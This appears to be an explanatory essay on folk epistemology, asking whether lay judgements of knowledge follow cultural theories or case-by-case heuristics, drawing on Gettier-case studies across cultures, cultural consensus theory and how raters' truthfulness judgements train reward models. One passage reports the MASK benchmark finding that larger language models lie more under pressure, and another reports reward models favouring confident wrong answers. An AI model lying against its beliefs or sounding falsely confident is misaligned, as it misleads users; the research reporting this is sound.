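# Do lay judgements of knowledge and truth follow one cultural theory or case-by-case heuristics?

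## What lay judgements of knowledge are, and how AI training uses them

Lay judgements of knowledge and truth are those that people without training in epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) make when they say that someone knows something or that a statement or text is true or truthful. Researchers call everyday thinking about knowledge, truth and evidence folk epistemology, and philosophers have run experiments on it since about 2001. It now also matters in practice to AI companies, because they pay people to judge language models' answers and then train the models on those judgements.

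Raters are people whom companies pay to score or compare texts. Suppose a rater must mark one of two answers about the capital of Vanuatu as more truthful. One is "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", and the other is "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". The capital is Port Vila, so a rater who looks it up has a fairly easy choice, though she may wonder how much credit a guess deserves. A rater who does not look it up has little to go on except the wording, which makes the wrong answer look better.

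Either way she reaches a verdict, and accounts differ on how. She may apply criteria shared by people in her culture, or by people everywhere. Or she may use a rule of thumb that this pair of answers brought to mind and another pair would not have. The central question about lay judgements is which of these accounts fits them, and the answer affects what we can conclude about what a model trained on such verdicts has learned.

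Both answers come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which attributed them to an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin. The two appeared in separate experiments, so no participant had to choose between them. In a simpler experiment, 25 US participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies to hard questions about capitals, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with an expression of certainty, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is…" as often as on expressions of certainty.

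An answer can therefore sound confident without the words "I'm sure". In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers had no hedge, though only 2.1% were openly assertive. Hedges were a weak guide to error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. If a rater had marked down every hedged answer, more than a third of the answers marked down would have been correct.

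### Four judgements that are easy to confuse

"Truthful" in the rater's task could mean several things. The table separates four judgements, where *p* is any claim, and shows how each applies to the two answers.

| Judgement | What it depends on | "I'm sure… Luganville" | "I'm not certain, but maybe… Port Vila" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person knows that *p* (a knowledge attribution) | The truth of *p*, and the person's belief and reasons | No on most accounts, since the claim is false | Doubtful: the claim is true, but the speaker hardly believes it |
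| *p* is true | How the world is | False | True |
| The speaker is truthful | Whether the speaker says what he or she believes | Yes, if the confidence is sincere | Yes, if the doubt is sincere |
| The text is factually accurate | All the claims in the text, weighed together | Inaccurate | Accurate |

The judgement about the speaker can differ from the other three in either direction. Someone who believes that Luganville is the capital and says "Port Vila" in order to mislead has said something true but has still lied. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. To find out what a model "believes", they asked it neutral questions several times and checked that the answers agreed.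 Then they gave the model a reason to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The results show that a measure of accuracy cannot also serve as a measure of honesty, though the figures are dated because the models are from early 2025 or earlier.

It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as "operationally undefined" wherever researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Partly for this reason, writers on AI tend to use "honest" only for statements that match the speaker's beliefs and "truthful" for statements that match the world, as *Truthful AI* (2021) does. In everyday speech, however, a truthful person is one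 who does not lie, and a rater given the word without a definition could reasonably take it that way.

Judging the accuracy of a text differs from judging one claim because the rater may have to weigh errors against each other. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a large set of ratings from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters an example about the 2024 European football championship, which Spain won in Berlin on 14 July. One answer names Spain as the winner but gets the day and city wrong. The other gets the day and city right but names England. Raters were to prefer the first answer, despite its two mistakes, because the user wanted to know who won.

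### What companies ask raters to judge

Companies mostly ask people to judge a text's factual accuracy as part of a broader judgement of which answer is better. The published instructions differ in details, some of which would change the verdict on a hedged answer.

OpenAI's instructions to the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are an early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told raters that a truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. They decided against measuring honesty because they could not infer the model's beliefs. In one of their examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the output should reject the premise rather than reply that the matter is unclear. Raters were told to put helpfulness first while producing the training data, and to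 put truthfulness first only in the final evaluations.

Wang and colleagues also put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. They encouraged raters to check claims on the internet and told them to mark an answer as "much better" when it is entirely correct and its rival contains a major mistake, so a rater who checks should strongly prefer the Port Vila answer.

Apple defines truthfulness differently again, according to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines*, a trade-press report on a leaked 170-page manual. Apple's raters judge truthfulness partly by whether they can verify the facts. But when the user has supplied a text to work from, an answer that adds outside information counts as "not truthful" even if the information is correct. Neither philosophers nor most users would recognise this sense of the word.

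Developers have written similar instructions for language models that rate answers in place of people. The "truthfulness" prompt in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) has a model score factual correctness from 0 to 4. The "honesty" rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is an exception, because it scores whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1 out of 5, and a hesitant answer that is entirely wrong gets 2. The sentence about Luganville would get the lowest mark on this rubric.

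None of these instructions requires the rater to decide whether the writer of an answer *knows* anything, whereas much of the experimental work on folk epistemology concerns the verb "know". That work is therefore at best indirect evidence about how raters judge whether an answer is truthful. There is some reason to suspect that the same things influence both judgements. In an experiment by Helen Fischer, whose abstract The Experimental Philosophy Blog published in May 2026, a person's conviction had more effect than the truth of the claim on whether participants said that the person knew it. A rater swayed by "I'm sure" would be making a similar mistake. But Fischer's participants judged a person and were told whether the claim was true, while raters judge a text and may have to find out for themselves whether it is true.

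### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings to train a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then train the language model further to get higher scores from the reward model.

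A reward model is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each question, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to give the rater's preferred answer the higher number as often as possible. (The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, discussed later along with what reward models learn.) The trained model predicts what raters would prefer, which may differ from what is true.

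The last step runs without raters. The language model writes an answer to a new question, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 questions in this step. They also added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training a model hard enough on an imperfect score produces answers that score well for reasons other than their quality.

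A single rater who picks Luganville does no harm. But if confident wording wins slightly more often than it should across thousands of comparisons, the reward model will tend to score it higher, and the language model will be more likely to produce it, even on questions no rater saw. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found something like this preference in current systems. Every reward model tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in front of it. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Raters are one possible source of this preference, but the results do not establish where it came from.

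Human ratings are now only one part of training. Lambert describes a longer process that also includes training on model answers and on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as mathematics. Wang and colleagues add that human feedback matters most where nobody can easily verify a response. The capital of Vanuatu is therefore an easy example, because a rater can look it up in an atlas.

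The way Wang and colleagues prepared their ratings could hide cultural differences. They drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five raters for each comparison. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the comparison if those three were still too far apart. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but if some raters disagree because they have different standards for what counts as true, it removes their ratings too. The high agreement in the finished data (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect) therefore doesn't rule out such differences among the original raters.

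### Justified true belief, and how experiments test it

A traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief provides a fixed standard to compare lay judgements against. It holds that someone knows a thing if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. The speaker who is sure about Luganville doesn't know, because his belief is false. The one who tentatively answers Port Vila is right, but he may not believe his answer.

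In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that meeting all three conditions is not enough for knowledge. Beebe reproduces a well-known example in *Experimental Epistemology*. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He is unaware that her Buick was recently stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is justified and true, but true only by luck. Stories like this are called Gettier cases, and most epistemologists hold that Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car.

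In a vignette experiment, people who are not philosophers read a short story like Bob's and answer a question about it. The researcher compares the answers of different groups, or of people who read slightly different versions. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked American college students whether Bob really knows or only believes that Jill drives an American car. Only 26% of students of European descent chose "really knows", compared with more than half of those of East Asian or South Asian descent. The finding started a long dispute, partly about the wording of the question. When Simon Cullen later offered Western participants a choice between "knows" and "does not know", 42% chose "knows". "Really knows" may well suggest certainty, which "knows" does not require.

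### Three candidate answers

In the theory model, each person applies the same criteria with the same weights to every case. The criteria or weights differ between cultures in the cultural version of the model, and are the same everywhere in the universal version. In the heuristics model, features of the case determine which of several rules of thumb a person uses, so the same person may judge by different standards on different occasions.

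Another story from the 2001 study shows why the choice is hard. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he doesn't know this has happened. Among the Western students, 32% said that Charles really knows the temperature, compared with 12% of the East Asian students. The East Asian students had been more likely than the Western students to say that Bob knows, so the difference can't be explained by their having a looser standard for knowledge. When Charles's whole community shared his ability, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

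Someone who favours separate cultural theories can read this as a lasting East Asian concern with whether a community accepts a way of forming beliefs. A defender of the heuristics model can reply that the detail about the community is a cue that triggered a different rule. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg also found in 2008 that people were less willing to credit Charles with knowledge just after reading a clear case of it. That effect disappeared when Cullen instructed participants to judge each story separately. This gives some support to the universal view, on which people may share one standard and differ mainly in what they think the researcher is asking.

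## The two models written out, and the tests that could separate them

The story of Charles and the rock fits every account because nobody had said in advance which answers would count against which account. Writing the accounts as formulas makes it possible to do so. Let P be the probability that a participant who has read a vignette answers "knows". Each model is a formula for predicting P from a description of the vignette.

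### The theory model

The theory model predicts the log-odds of "knows", which are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of "knows". Log-odds of 0 mean P is 50%, and positive log-odds mean P is above 50%. Statisticians like this scale because they can add up the effects of any number of considerations without pushing P below 0% or above 100%.

log[P / (1 − P)] = a(c) + w₁(c)·x₁ + w₂(c)·x₂ + … + wₙ(c)·xₙ

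The *x*'s are the *n* features of the case that matter. For example, x₁ could be 1 if the character's belief is true and 0 if it is false, x₂ could be 1 if she has good reasons for it, and x₃ could be 1 if it is true only by luck. Each *w* is the weight of a feature, *a* is a constant for people's general readiness to say "knows", and *c* is the participant's culture. Only the cultural version includes *c*, and nothing else may change the weights in either version. If luck's weight is −3 in a story about cars, it must also be −3 in a story about temperatures.

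In an invented example, culture A has a constant of −4, weights of 3 each for truth and good reasons, and a weight of −3 for luck. An ordinary case of knowledge then has log-odds of 2, so 88% of people say "knows". A Gettier case has log-odds of −1, so 27% do. Culture B differs only in its weight for luck, which is −1, so 73% say "knows" in the same Gettier case.

The features in the theory model need not be ones that philosophers approve of. The theory could give a character's conviction a large, fixed weight, although few epistemologists would share such a theory. Fischer's finding that conviction had more effect than truth is therefore not in itself evidence against the model.

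People also don't have to do the sum consciously. Boyd and Nagel (2013), in *The Reliability of Epistemic Intuitions*, point out that we judge who knows what without consulting an explicit theory, and sometimes can't say why we responded as we did. In an example they borrow from the 14th-century philosopher Peter of Mantua, you see Plato running, mistake him for Socrates and confidently believe that Socrates is running. Socrates happens to be running too, in a distant city. Someone who thinks knowledge is just confident true belief ought to say that you know this, but may still feel that you don't. Nagel's *Epistemic Intuitions* (2007) treats such reactions as signs of a "tacit theory of knowledge". Fast judgements that people struggle to explain are therefore no evidence for the heuristics model.

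### The heuristics model

In the heuristics model, P is an average over several rules of thumb. Statisticians call such an average a mixture.

P = π₁(z)·q₁(x) + π₂(z)·q₂(x) + … + πₘ(z)·qₘ(x)

Here *m* is the number of rules, and qᵣ(x) is the probability that rule *r* leads to the answer "knows" in a case with features *x*. Other features, *z*, affect which rule a participant uses, such as the wording of the question, the topic, or whether anyone can check the answer. A participant uses rule *r* with probability πᵣ(z), and these probabilities add up to 1 across the *m* rules.

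Suppose there are two rules, again with invented numbers. People who go by correctness say "knows" for 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. People who go by confidence say "knows" for 90% of speakers who sound sure and 20% of those who hesitate. Two versions of a vignette differ only in setting. In both, a man is sure that the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, and participants are told that he is wrong. If he is at a quiz, 90% of participants go by correctness and the rest by confidence, so P is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 13.5%. If he is chatting with friends, only 20% go by correctness, and P is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 73%.

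Cultures can differ under this model too, because a quiz may prompt people to use the correctness rule more often in one country than in another. A difference between countries therefore does not, on its own, establish that they have separate cultural theories.

The effect of being able to check an answer is hard to test, because a rater with an atlas has information that a rater without one lacks. A defender of the theory model can say that both raters want to know whether the claim is true, and that the one without the atlas uses confidence as evidence of truth because she has no better evidence. A fair test has to give all raters the same facts and vary only the setting.

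### What each model predicts

The table shows the expected results of four tests. "Condition" means the type of case, such as a Gettier case or an ordinary case of knowledge. A good study uses several vignettes for each condition.

| Test | Cultural theory | Universal theory | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the variance lie? | A large country-by-condition component, stable across vignettes | A large condition component, with little due to country | Large differences between vignettes in the same condition; any country differences vary with the vignette |
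| Do weights estimated on some cases predict others? | Yes within a culture, less well across cultures | Yes, within and across cultures | Only if the new cases call up the same rules |
| Does rewording change the answer when the facts stay the same? | No | No | Yes, if the new wording calls up a different rule |
| Do one person's answers cohere? | Yes, by her culture's standard | Yes, by a standard everyone shares | Within groups of similar cases, but not between them |

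The predictions about variance come from subtracting one culture's log-odds from the other's. With the numbers above, everything cancels except the weight of luck, so the difference between cultures A and B is 0 in ordinary cases and −2 in every Gettier case, whatever the story is about. A country-by-condition component measures this change in the difference from one condition to another. A difference between countries that is the same in every condition is much less interesting, because it may only mean that people in one country say "knows" more readily.

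If the countries differ instead in which rules their people use, the gap should be wide in some Gettier stories and narrow or reversed in others. A study with one Gettier vignette can't test this. That is one reason the Buick result in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), where Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued for cultural variation, could not show which model is right.

Comparing countries by percentages can also mislead. Suppose two countries have the same weights, but the constant is higher by 1 in the second. A case where P is 50% in the first country will be at 73% in the second, while a case at 88% will be at only 95%. The gap seems to depend on the type of case even though the criteria are identical, so researchers should compare countries on the log-odds scale.

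To test whether weights carry over, a researcher estimates them on some of the vignettes and uses them to predict the answers to the rest. The hardest version of this test applies to the universal theory, which implies that weights estimated in Japan should predict answers in Brazil as well as Brazilian weights do. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a reasonable benchmark is how well participants' answers predict their own answers to the same vignettes a few weeks later. If the vignettes are all alike, the test can't separate the two models, because the heuristics model also predicts that the weights will carry over.

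Rewording questions about knowledge does change people's answers, as the results for "really knows" and "knows" suggested. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* found that, across 11 countries, practical stakes affected answers when the question was asked one way but not when it was asked another way. Such results are compatible with the theory model if the two wordings differ in meaning, as "really knows" and "knows" arguably do. It would be stronger evidence against the model if participants agreed that two questions meant the same thing but still answered them differently.

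Testing coherence requires many answers from each person, because group percentages can hide what individuals do. If half the participants always go by correctness and the other half always go by confidence, the group will look like a mixture even though nobody switches rules. Each person would then have a theory, but it would be neither cultural nor universal. Education researchers similarly dispute whether students think about knowledge the same way across subjects.

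### Cultural consensus theory: finding an answer key in people's agreement

Anthropologists have a method for testing whether a group shares one set of answers when the researcher doesn't know the answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for fieldworkers whose informants contradict each other. The idea is that two people who know a subject will agree more often than two people who are guessing. Two tennis players, for example, should agree about the rules of tennis more often than two people who have never played.

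The method makes three assumptions. First, every question has one correct answer for the whole group, where "correct" means correct according to the group's shared culture. Second, people answer independently of each other. Third, a given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question, which implies that the questions are equally hard.

A person's competence, *D*, is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. When she doesn't know, she guesses among *L* options and is right 1/L of the time. Someone with a competence of 0.7 who faces five options should therefore get 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 76%, of the answers right. Two people's answers match if both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both make the same guess. Adding these up gives the expected proportion of matches, *M*:

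M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The researcher can observe M but not the competences. Rearranging the formula removes the matches that come from guessing:

D₁D₂ = (L·M − 1)/(L − 1)

For true-or-false questions, the corrected agreement between two people is 2M − 1, where M is the proportion of questions they answer the same way. Two people who match half the time, as they would by tossing coins, get a corrected agreement of zero.

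Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each mark 100 statements as true or false. Ana and Ben match on 74 of them, Ana and Carla on 70, and Ben and Carla on 65. The corrected figures are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and each is the product of two people's competences. Ana's competence squared must be 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Carla's is 0.5. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the competences that fit best.

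Competence then determines how much each person's vote counts towards the answer key. Counting lucky guesses, Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carla 75%, so the odds that each is right are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If Ana marks a statement "true" and the others mark it "false", the odds that it is true are 9 to 4 × 3, or 9 to 12. The answer in the key will be "false", but the probability that this is correct is only 57%.

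The researcher still has to check that the group shares a single answer key. If it does, one number per person should account for nearly all the agreement in the group. Factor analysis breaks the table of agreements into separate patterns, and the eigenvalue of each pattern measures its size. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first pattern. The minimum ratio is a convention. *N of questions*, a technical note on the method, sets it at 4 to 1, while other researchers accept 3 to 1.

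Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over 5. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on the real answers, and the answer key they inferred was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With just four of the students, two strong and two weak, the key was right on 37.

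Data from the same town can pass the check on one topic and fail it on another. When 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two patterns were almost equal, at 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues wondered whether the town had two rival traditions, but the 12 people with positive scores on the first pattern didn't share an answer key either. The researchers concluded that the informants had no coherent common beliefs about hot and cold medicine.

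Raters' answering habits can also be mistaken for knowledge. Suppose three raters know nothing and mark 80% of statements "true" at random. Any two will agree on about 68% of the statements, and the formula will give each rater a competence of about 0.6. Later versions of the method try to correct for this. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) estimate response tendencies separately from competence, and Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, allow for individual guessing biases and differences in difficulty.

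### Why agreement does not establish a theory

Cultural consensus theory looks well suited to lay judgements of knowledge. Vignettes can serve as the questions, with "knows" and "doesn't know" as the possible answers. The universal theory predicts a single answer key for participants from all countries. The cultural theory predicts an answer key within each country and, in the pooled data, a large second pattern that separates the countries.

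But people who share a heuristic also share answers. Suppose a group's rule is to mark confident statements "true" and hesitant ones "false", and each person follows it with some probability *h* and otherwise guesses. The expected proportion of matches between two members is then h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁h₂)/L, which is the same formula with *h* in place of *D*. The group will pass the check and its members will appear highly competent, even though the key will wrongly mark a confident statement that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu as "true".

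People can use several heuristics and still produce the same result. If everyone applies the same rule to a given question, that question has one shared answer, even if they apply a different rule to the next. The method tests whether people agree on each question, but not whether their answers to different questions follow from the same criteria, which is what the theory model claims. A failure would count against a shared theory, at least if the participants understood the questions, but a pass is compatible with all three accounts.

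The one wrong answer in the students' key came from a shared mistake. Most of the students accepted the statement that Burton was the last name of the star of *Spartacus*. The star was Kirk Douglas, but Richard Burton starred in other films about the ancient world, which may explain the confusion. Romney and colleagues admit that they can never fully guard against such errors. These errors matter less in a study of what a culture believes about contagion, because the shared belief is what the researcher wants to find out.

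### When a heuristic counts as a bias

Gerken (2017), in *On Folk Epistemology*, argues that everyday knowledge attributions come from cognitive heuristics, which lead to systematic mistakes. On his view, the requirements for knowing something stay the same from one conversation to another, and people's judgements depart from them. Spicer (2007), in *Knowledge and the Heuristics of Folk Epistemology*, had already linked knowledge attributions to heuristics.

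In one of Gerken's examples, Kim leaves a glass of water on a table and sees it there when she returns. It seems natural to say she knows there is water in the glass, but less natural once someone mentions that her husband could have replaced the water with gin. Gerken regards this reluctance to say she knows as a bias. It could also be sensible caution, so he needs a reason to call it a mistake.

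On OUPblog he explains that such a reason must come from theory and not from the judgements alone. Psychologists who study biases compare people's answers with an independent "gold standard", often a rule of logic or probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and nobody concluded that probability theory needed revising. Likewise, researchers may call a pattern of judgements about knowledge a bias only if they have good theoretical grounds for thinking that the judgements are wrong.

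The difficulty is that epistemologists agree about much less than probability theorists do. Contextualists, for example, hold that the meaning of "know" varies with the speaker's concerns, so they could say that Kim "knows" in the first conversation but not in the one about gin, and that nobody has made a mistake. Gerken accepts that his own standards are open to debate and revision.

Gerken appeals to a bias or a habit of communication to explain why people deny knowledge when the stakes are high, when someone has mentioned a remote possibility of error, or when the person being judged can't state her reasons. In his review of Gerken's book, Beebe expects critics to object as well that so many findings conflict with Gerken's view because it is wrong. Beebe is fairly sympathetic to Gerken, and says that he bases these explanations on established psychology rather than inventing them to save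 his view. But Beebe also warns that scientists often choose a simple new theory over a complicated traditional one when both fit the evidence equally well.

This objection applies to the claim that people are biased, but the heuristics model doesn't need that claim. Researchers don't have to decide which rule is right to show that people switch between rules. Raters who check facts are also an easier case than participants who judge Kim, because their answers can often be compared with an independent standard that nobody disputes. If a rater prefers the confident sentence about Luganville, an atlas is enough to show that she is wrong.

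### Holding a theory and applying it with error

Defenders of the theory model respond to evidence of inconsistency by saying that people may hold a theory and misapply it, just as someone who understands long division can still get a sum wrong. Boyd and Nagel note that people agree strongly about simple cases, such as a justified belief that is false. They think this makes it more plausible that weaker agreement about subtle cases comes from the task, for instance from difficulty following the story. Nagel goes further and attributes the agreement to a capacity that all cultures share, but Stich disputes that explanation.

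The reply is reasonable, but it could explain away any result unless its defenders limit what counts as an error. The simplest limit is to assume that errors are random. Suppose that a theory predicts 27% "knows" for a Gettier case, and that 30% of participants lose track and guess. The observed figure will be 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 34%. Random guessing can pull a percentage towards 50% but never past it, so guessing alone cannot explain a rise from 27% to 73% when the setting changes.

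Random errors should also become rarer when participants have more time or have to show that they understood the story. Cullen found that telling participants to judge each story separately removed an order effect, which fits this prediction. This isn't decisive, because people who rely on shortcuts may also abandon them when told to take care. A more useful test is whether careful participants' answers to all the cases come to fit one set of weights. The theory model predicts that they will, whereas the heuristics model allows careful people to keep using different rules for different cases.

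### When no data could decide

A version of the theory model that lets the weights vary with context can match any mixture. For example, suppose a second man makes the same mistake about Luganville as the first, but hesitantly. At the quiz, the two rules described earlier predict "knows" 13.5% of the time for the man who is sure and 6.5% for the man who hesitates. Among friends, they predict 73% and 17%.

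A defender of the theory model can reproduce all four figures by giving confidence a weight of about 0.8 at quizzes and 2.6 among friends, with a different constant for each setting. The fit is unimpressive because two adjustable numbers can always fit the two percentages in each setting. With more features, the theorist also needs weights for combinations of features, but the fit will again be perfect. Statisticians say such models are not identifiable, meaning that they imply the same data, so more data of the same kind can't separate them.

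The heuristics model has the same problem in reverse. If its defenders can add rules freely, they can call any theory a rule and claim that every case triggers it.

Both sides therefore have to claim less. Defenders of a theory should list the relevant features in advance and keep their weights the same in every setting, so they would have to predict that confidence makes the same difference to the log-odds at the quiz as among friends. Before seeing any answers, defenders of heuristics should commit to a few rules and say which wordings or topics trigger each one. It would also help to have participants rate how clearly the man knows on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of answering "yes" or "no". The ratings should tend to form two clusters if people use two different rules, and mostly a single cluster if they apply one set of weights.

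Even these restrictions would not settle the disagreement between Gerken and the contextualists. Both expect people's answers about Kim to change when someone mentions the gin. They disagree about whether people who change their minds are making a mistake, and another vignette experiment would not show which side is right.

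## Gettier cases across cultures

The first apparent evidence for separate cultural theories of knowledge came from very few people. In Weinberg, Nichols and Stich's 2001 study, 23 students of East Asian descent and 23 of South Asian descent judged whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car. Thirteen of the East Asian students and 14 of the South Asian students said he does. If two of the East Asian students had answered differently, that group would have had no majority for "really knows". The study also had no matching story in which Bob plainly does know, so the students may have cared less about luck than Western students did, or may simply have been readier to say "knows".

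Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the test with the car story and found no cultural difference. Seyedsayamdost (2015) also found none. John Turri (2013) presented one of the 2001 stories in stages to 27 people in India, and 85% of them denied that the character had knowledge. Turri changed the presentation, so this wasn't a strict replication. But if South Asians had a theory of knowledge that gave luck little weight, splitting the story into parts should not have produced such a large majority.

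### Four countries and two ways of asking

Turri's participants and those in the 2001 study read the stories in English, so their answers are little evidence about the words for "know" in other languages. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. Stich had co-written the 2001 paper and disputed Nagel's view that all cultures share a capacity for recognising knowledge, so he was unlikely to be biased towards finding agreement across cultures.

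In one Gettier case, Paul Jones worries because his wife Mary is late home. He rings a hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, so he believes his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman with the same name, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack, so his belief is true by luck. In the other Gettier case, Luke sees convincing evidence that his colleague Victor has been to Las Vegas. Victor faked the trip, but another colleague secretly went there. For comparison, participants also read about Albert, who sees a red table in good light, and Emma, who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one.

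Participants answered two questions about knowledge after each story. The plain question was whether the character knows, yes or no. The contrast question offered a choice between "knows" and "feels like he knows, but doesn't actually know". The researchers added it because people sometimes use "know" for what someone merely felt sure of. A fan whose team has lost might say, "I just knew we were going to win."

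On the contrast question, between 65% and 95% of participants denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, and the countries did not differ significantly. On the plain question, only about a third of Bengali speakers denied that Paul or Luke knew, whereas most participants in the other countries denied it. Machery and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the Bengali verb *jáná*, which doesn't always separate knowing from believing. If they are right, the plain question had a different meaning in Bengali, and these answers are weak evidence about Indian standards for knowledge. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the answers, so it needs a separate test.

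Answers also varied with the story. In the Brazilian sample, 24 of 37 people denied knowledge in the Las Vegas story and 35 did so in the hospital story, which match the lowest and highest figures on the contrast question. The ordinary knowledge case, in which a man looks at a red table, also has little in common with the Gettier case in which a man rings hospitals, so something other than luck could explain why people judged the two kinds of case differently.

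The researchers also dropped anyone who thought a character's belief was unjustified in any of the stories, because a Gettier case requires a justified belief. This and other exclusions reduced the sample from 521 participants to 245. The results were similar when the researchers put back everyone who had understood the stories.

### From four countries to 23

Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested the hospital story in 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, for *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. They kept the answers of 2,230 of their 2,838 participants. On the contrast question, a majority at 23 of the 24 sites denied that Paul knew, usually between 70% and 90%. One of these sites was a community of Nasa people in Colombia, which the researchers describe as non-industrialised. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few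 to support a conclusion either way.

The plain question produced much less agreement. In Portugal, Britain, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, most people said the protagonist didn't know, while in France, Italy, Iran, Lebanon and the Bedouin group, most said the protagonist did. At the other 13 sites, the answers did not differ significantly from an even split. These groups don't resemble the division between Western and Asian students reported in 2001, and the researchers found no clear geographical or linguistic pattern.

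After adjusting for age, personality and other characteristics, the odds of denying knowledge were 4.5 times as high in Brazil as in France on the plain question, and 3.5 times as high on the contrast question. Two countries can therefore share a majority answer but differ considerably in how strongly people lean towards it.

One story with no control cannot show whether Brazilians give luck more weight than the French do or are just less willing to say that anyone knows anything. Translation or habits of answering questionnaires could explain the second difference.

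### The claim of a universal core

After the four-country study, Machery and colleagues proposed that people may have an "innate and universal core folk epistemology". On this view, every culture has a concept of knowledge that requires more than justified true belief. They later admitted that four countries were too few to support the claim, but thought the answers from 23 countries strengthened it.

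The core claim is only that luck counts against knowledge everywhere, so different cultures could still reject different Gettier cases. This is weaker than the universal theory, in which luck has the same weight everywhere. With the invented weights used earlier, cultures A and B would share a core even though 27% of people say "knows" in one and 73% in the other. The evidence for a core is fairly good, at least for the hospital story, but we would expect the same evidence if cultures had different theories that all counted luck against knowledge.

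People who attribute knowledge to Paul are a problem for the core claim. Machery and colleagues suggest that these people have the right concept but misapply it, much as readers at first reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", although it is grammatical. The researchers' evidence comes from a test of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The odds of denying knowledge were about twice as high among people who solved all three as among people who solved none, and nearly three times as high on the contrast question.

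This shows that people who solve puzzles tend to deny that Paul knows, but not that anyone changes their mind after thinking harder. The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies found no effect of reflection on judgements about philosophical cases. Their results for personality also fit the explanation badly. If saying that Paul knows were a careless mistake, careful people should make it less often, but people who described themselves as disciplined and reliable were less likely to deny that he knows. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would.

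### A hospital and a broken clock

In a further experiment, reported in *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), Machery, Stich and colleagues found that the story could affect people's answers more than their country did. They compared the hospital story with one about Wanda, who glances at a station clock that shows 4:15. The clock has been broken for two days, but the time happens to be 4:15. Participants in four countries read the hospital story, then the story of Emma and the fake diamond, then the one about Wanda. The table gives the percentage who denied that Paul knew and the percentage who denied that Wanda did.

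| Country | Hospital, plain question | Clock, plain question | Hospital, contrast question | Clock, contrast question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 38% | 86% | 54% |
| Brazil | 85% | 36% | 96% | 57% |
| India | 36% | 28% | 88% | 57% |
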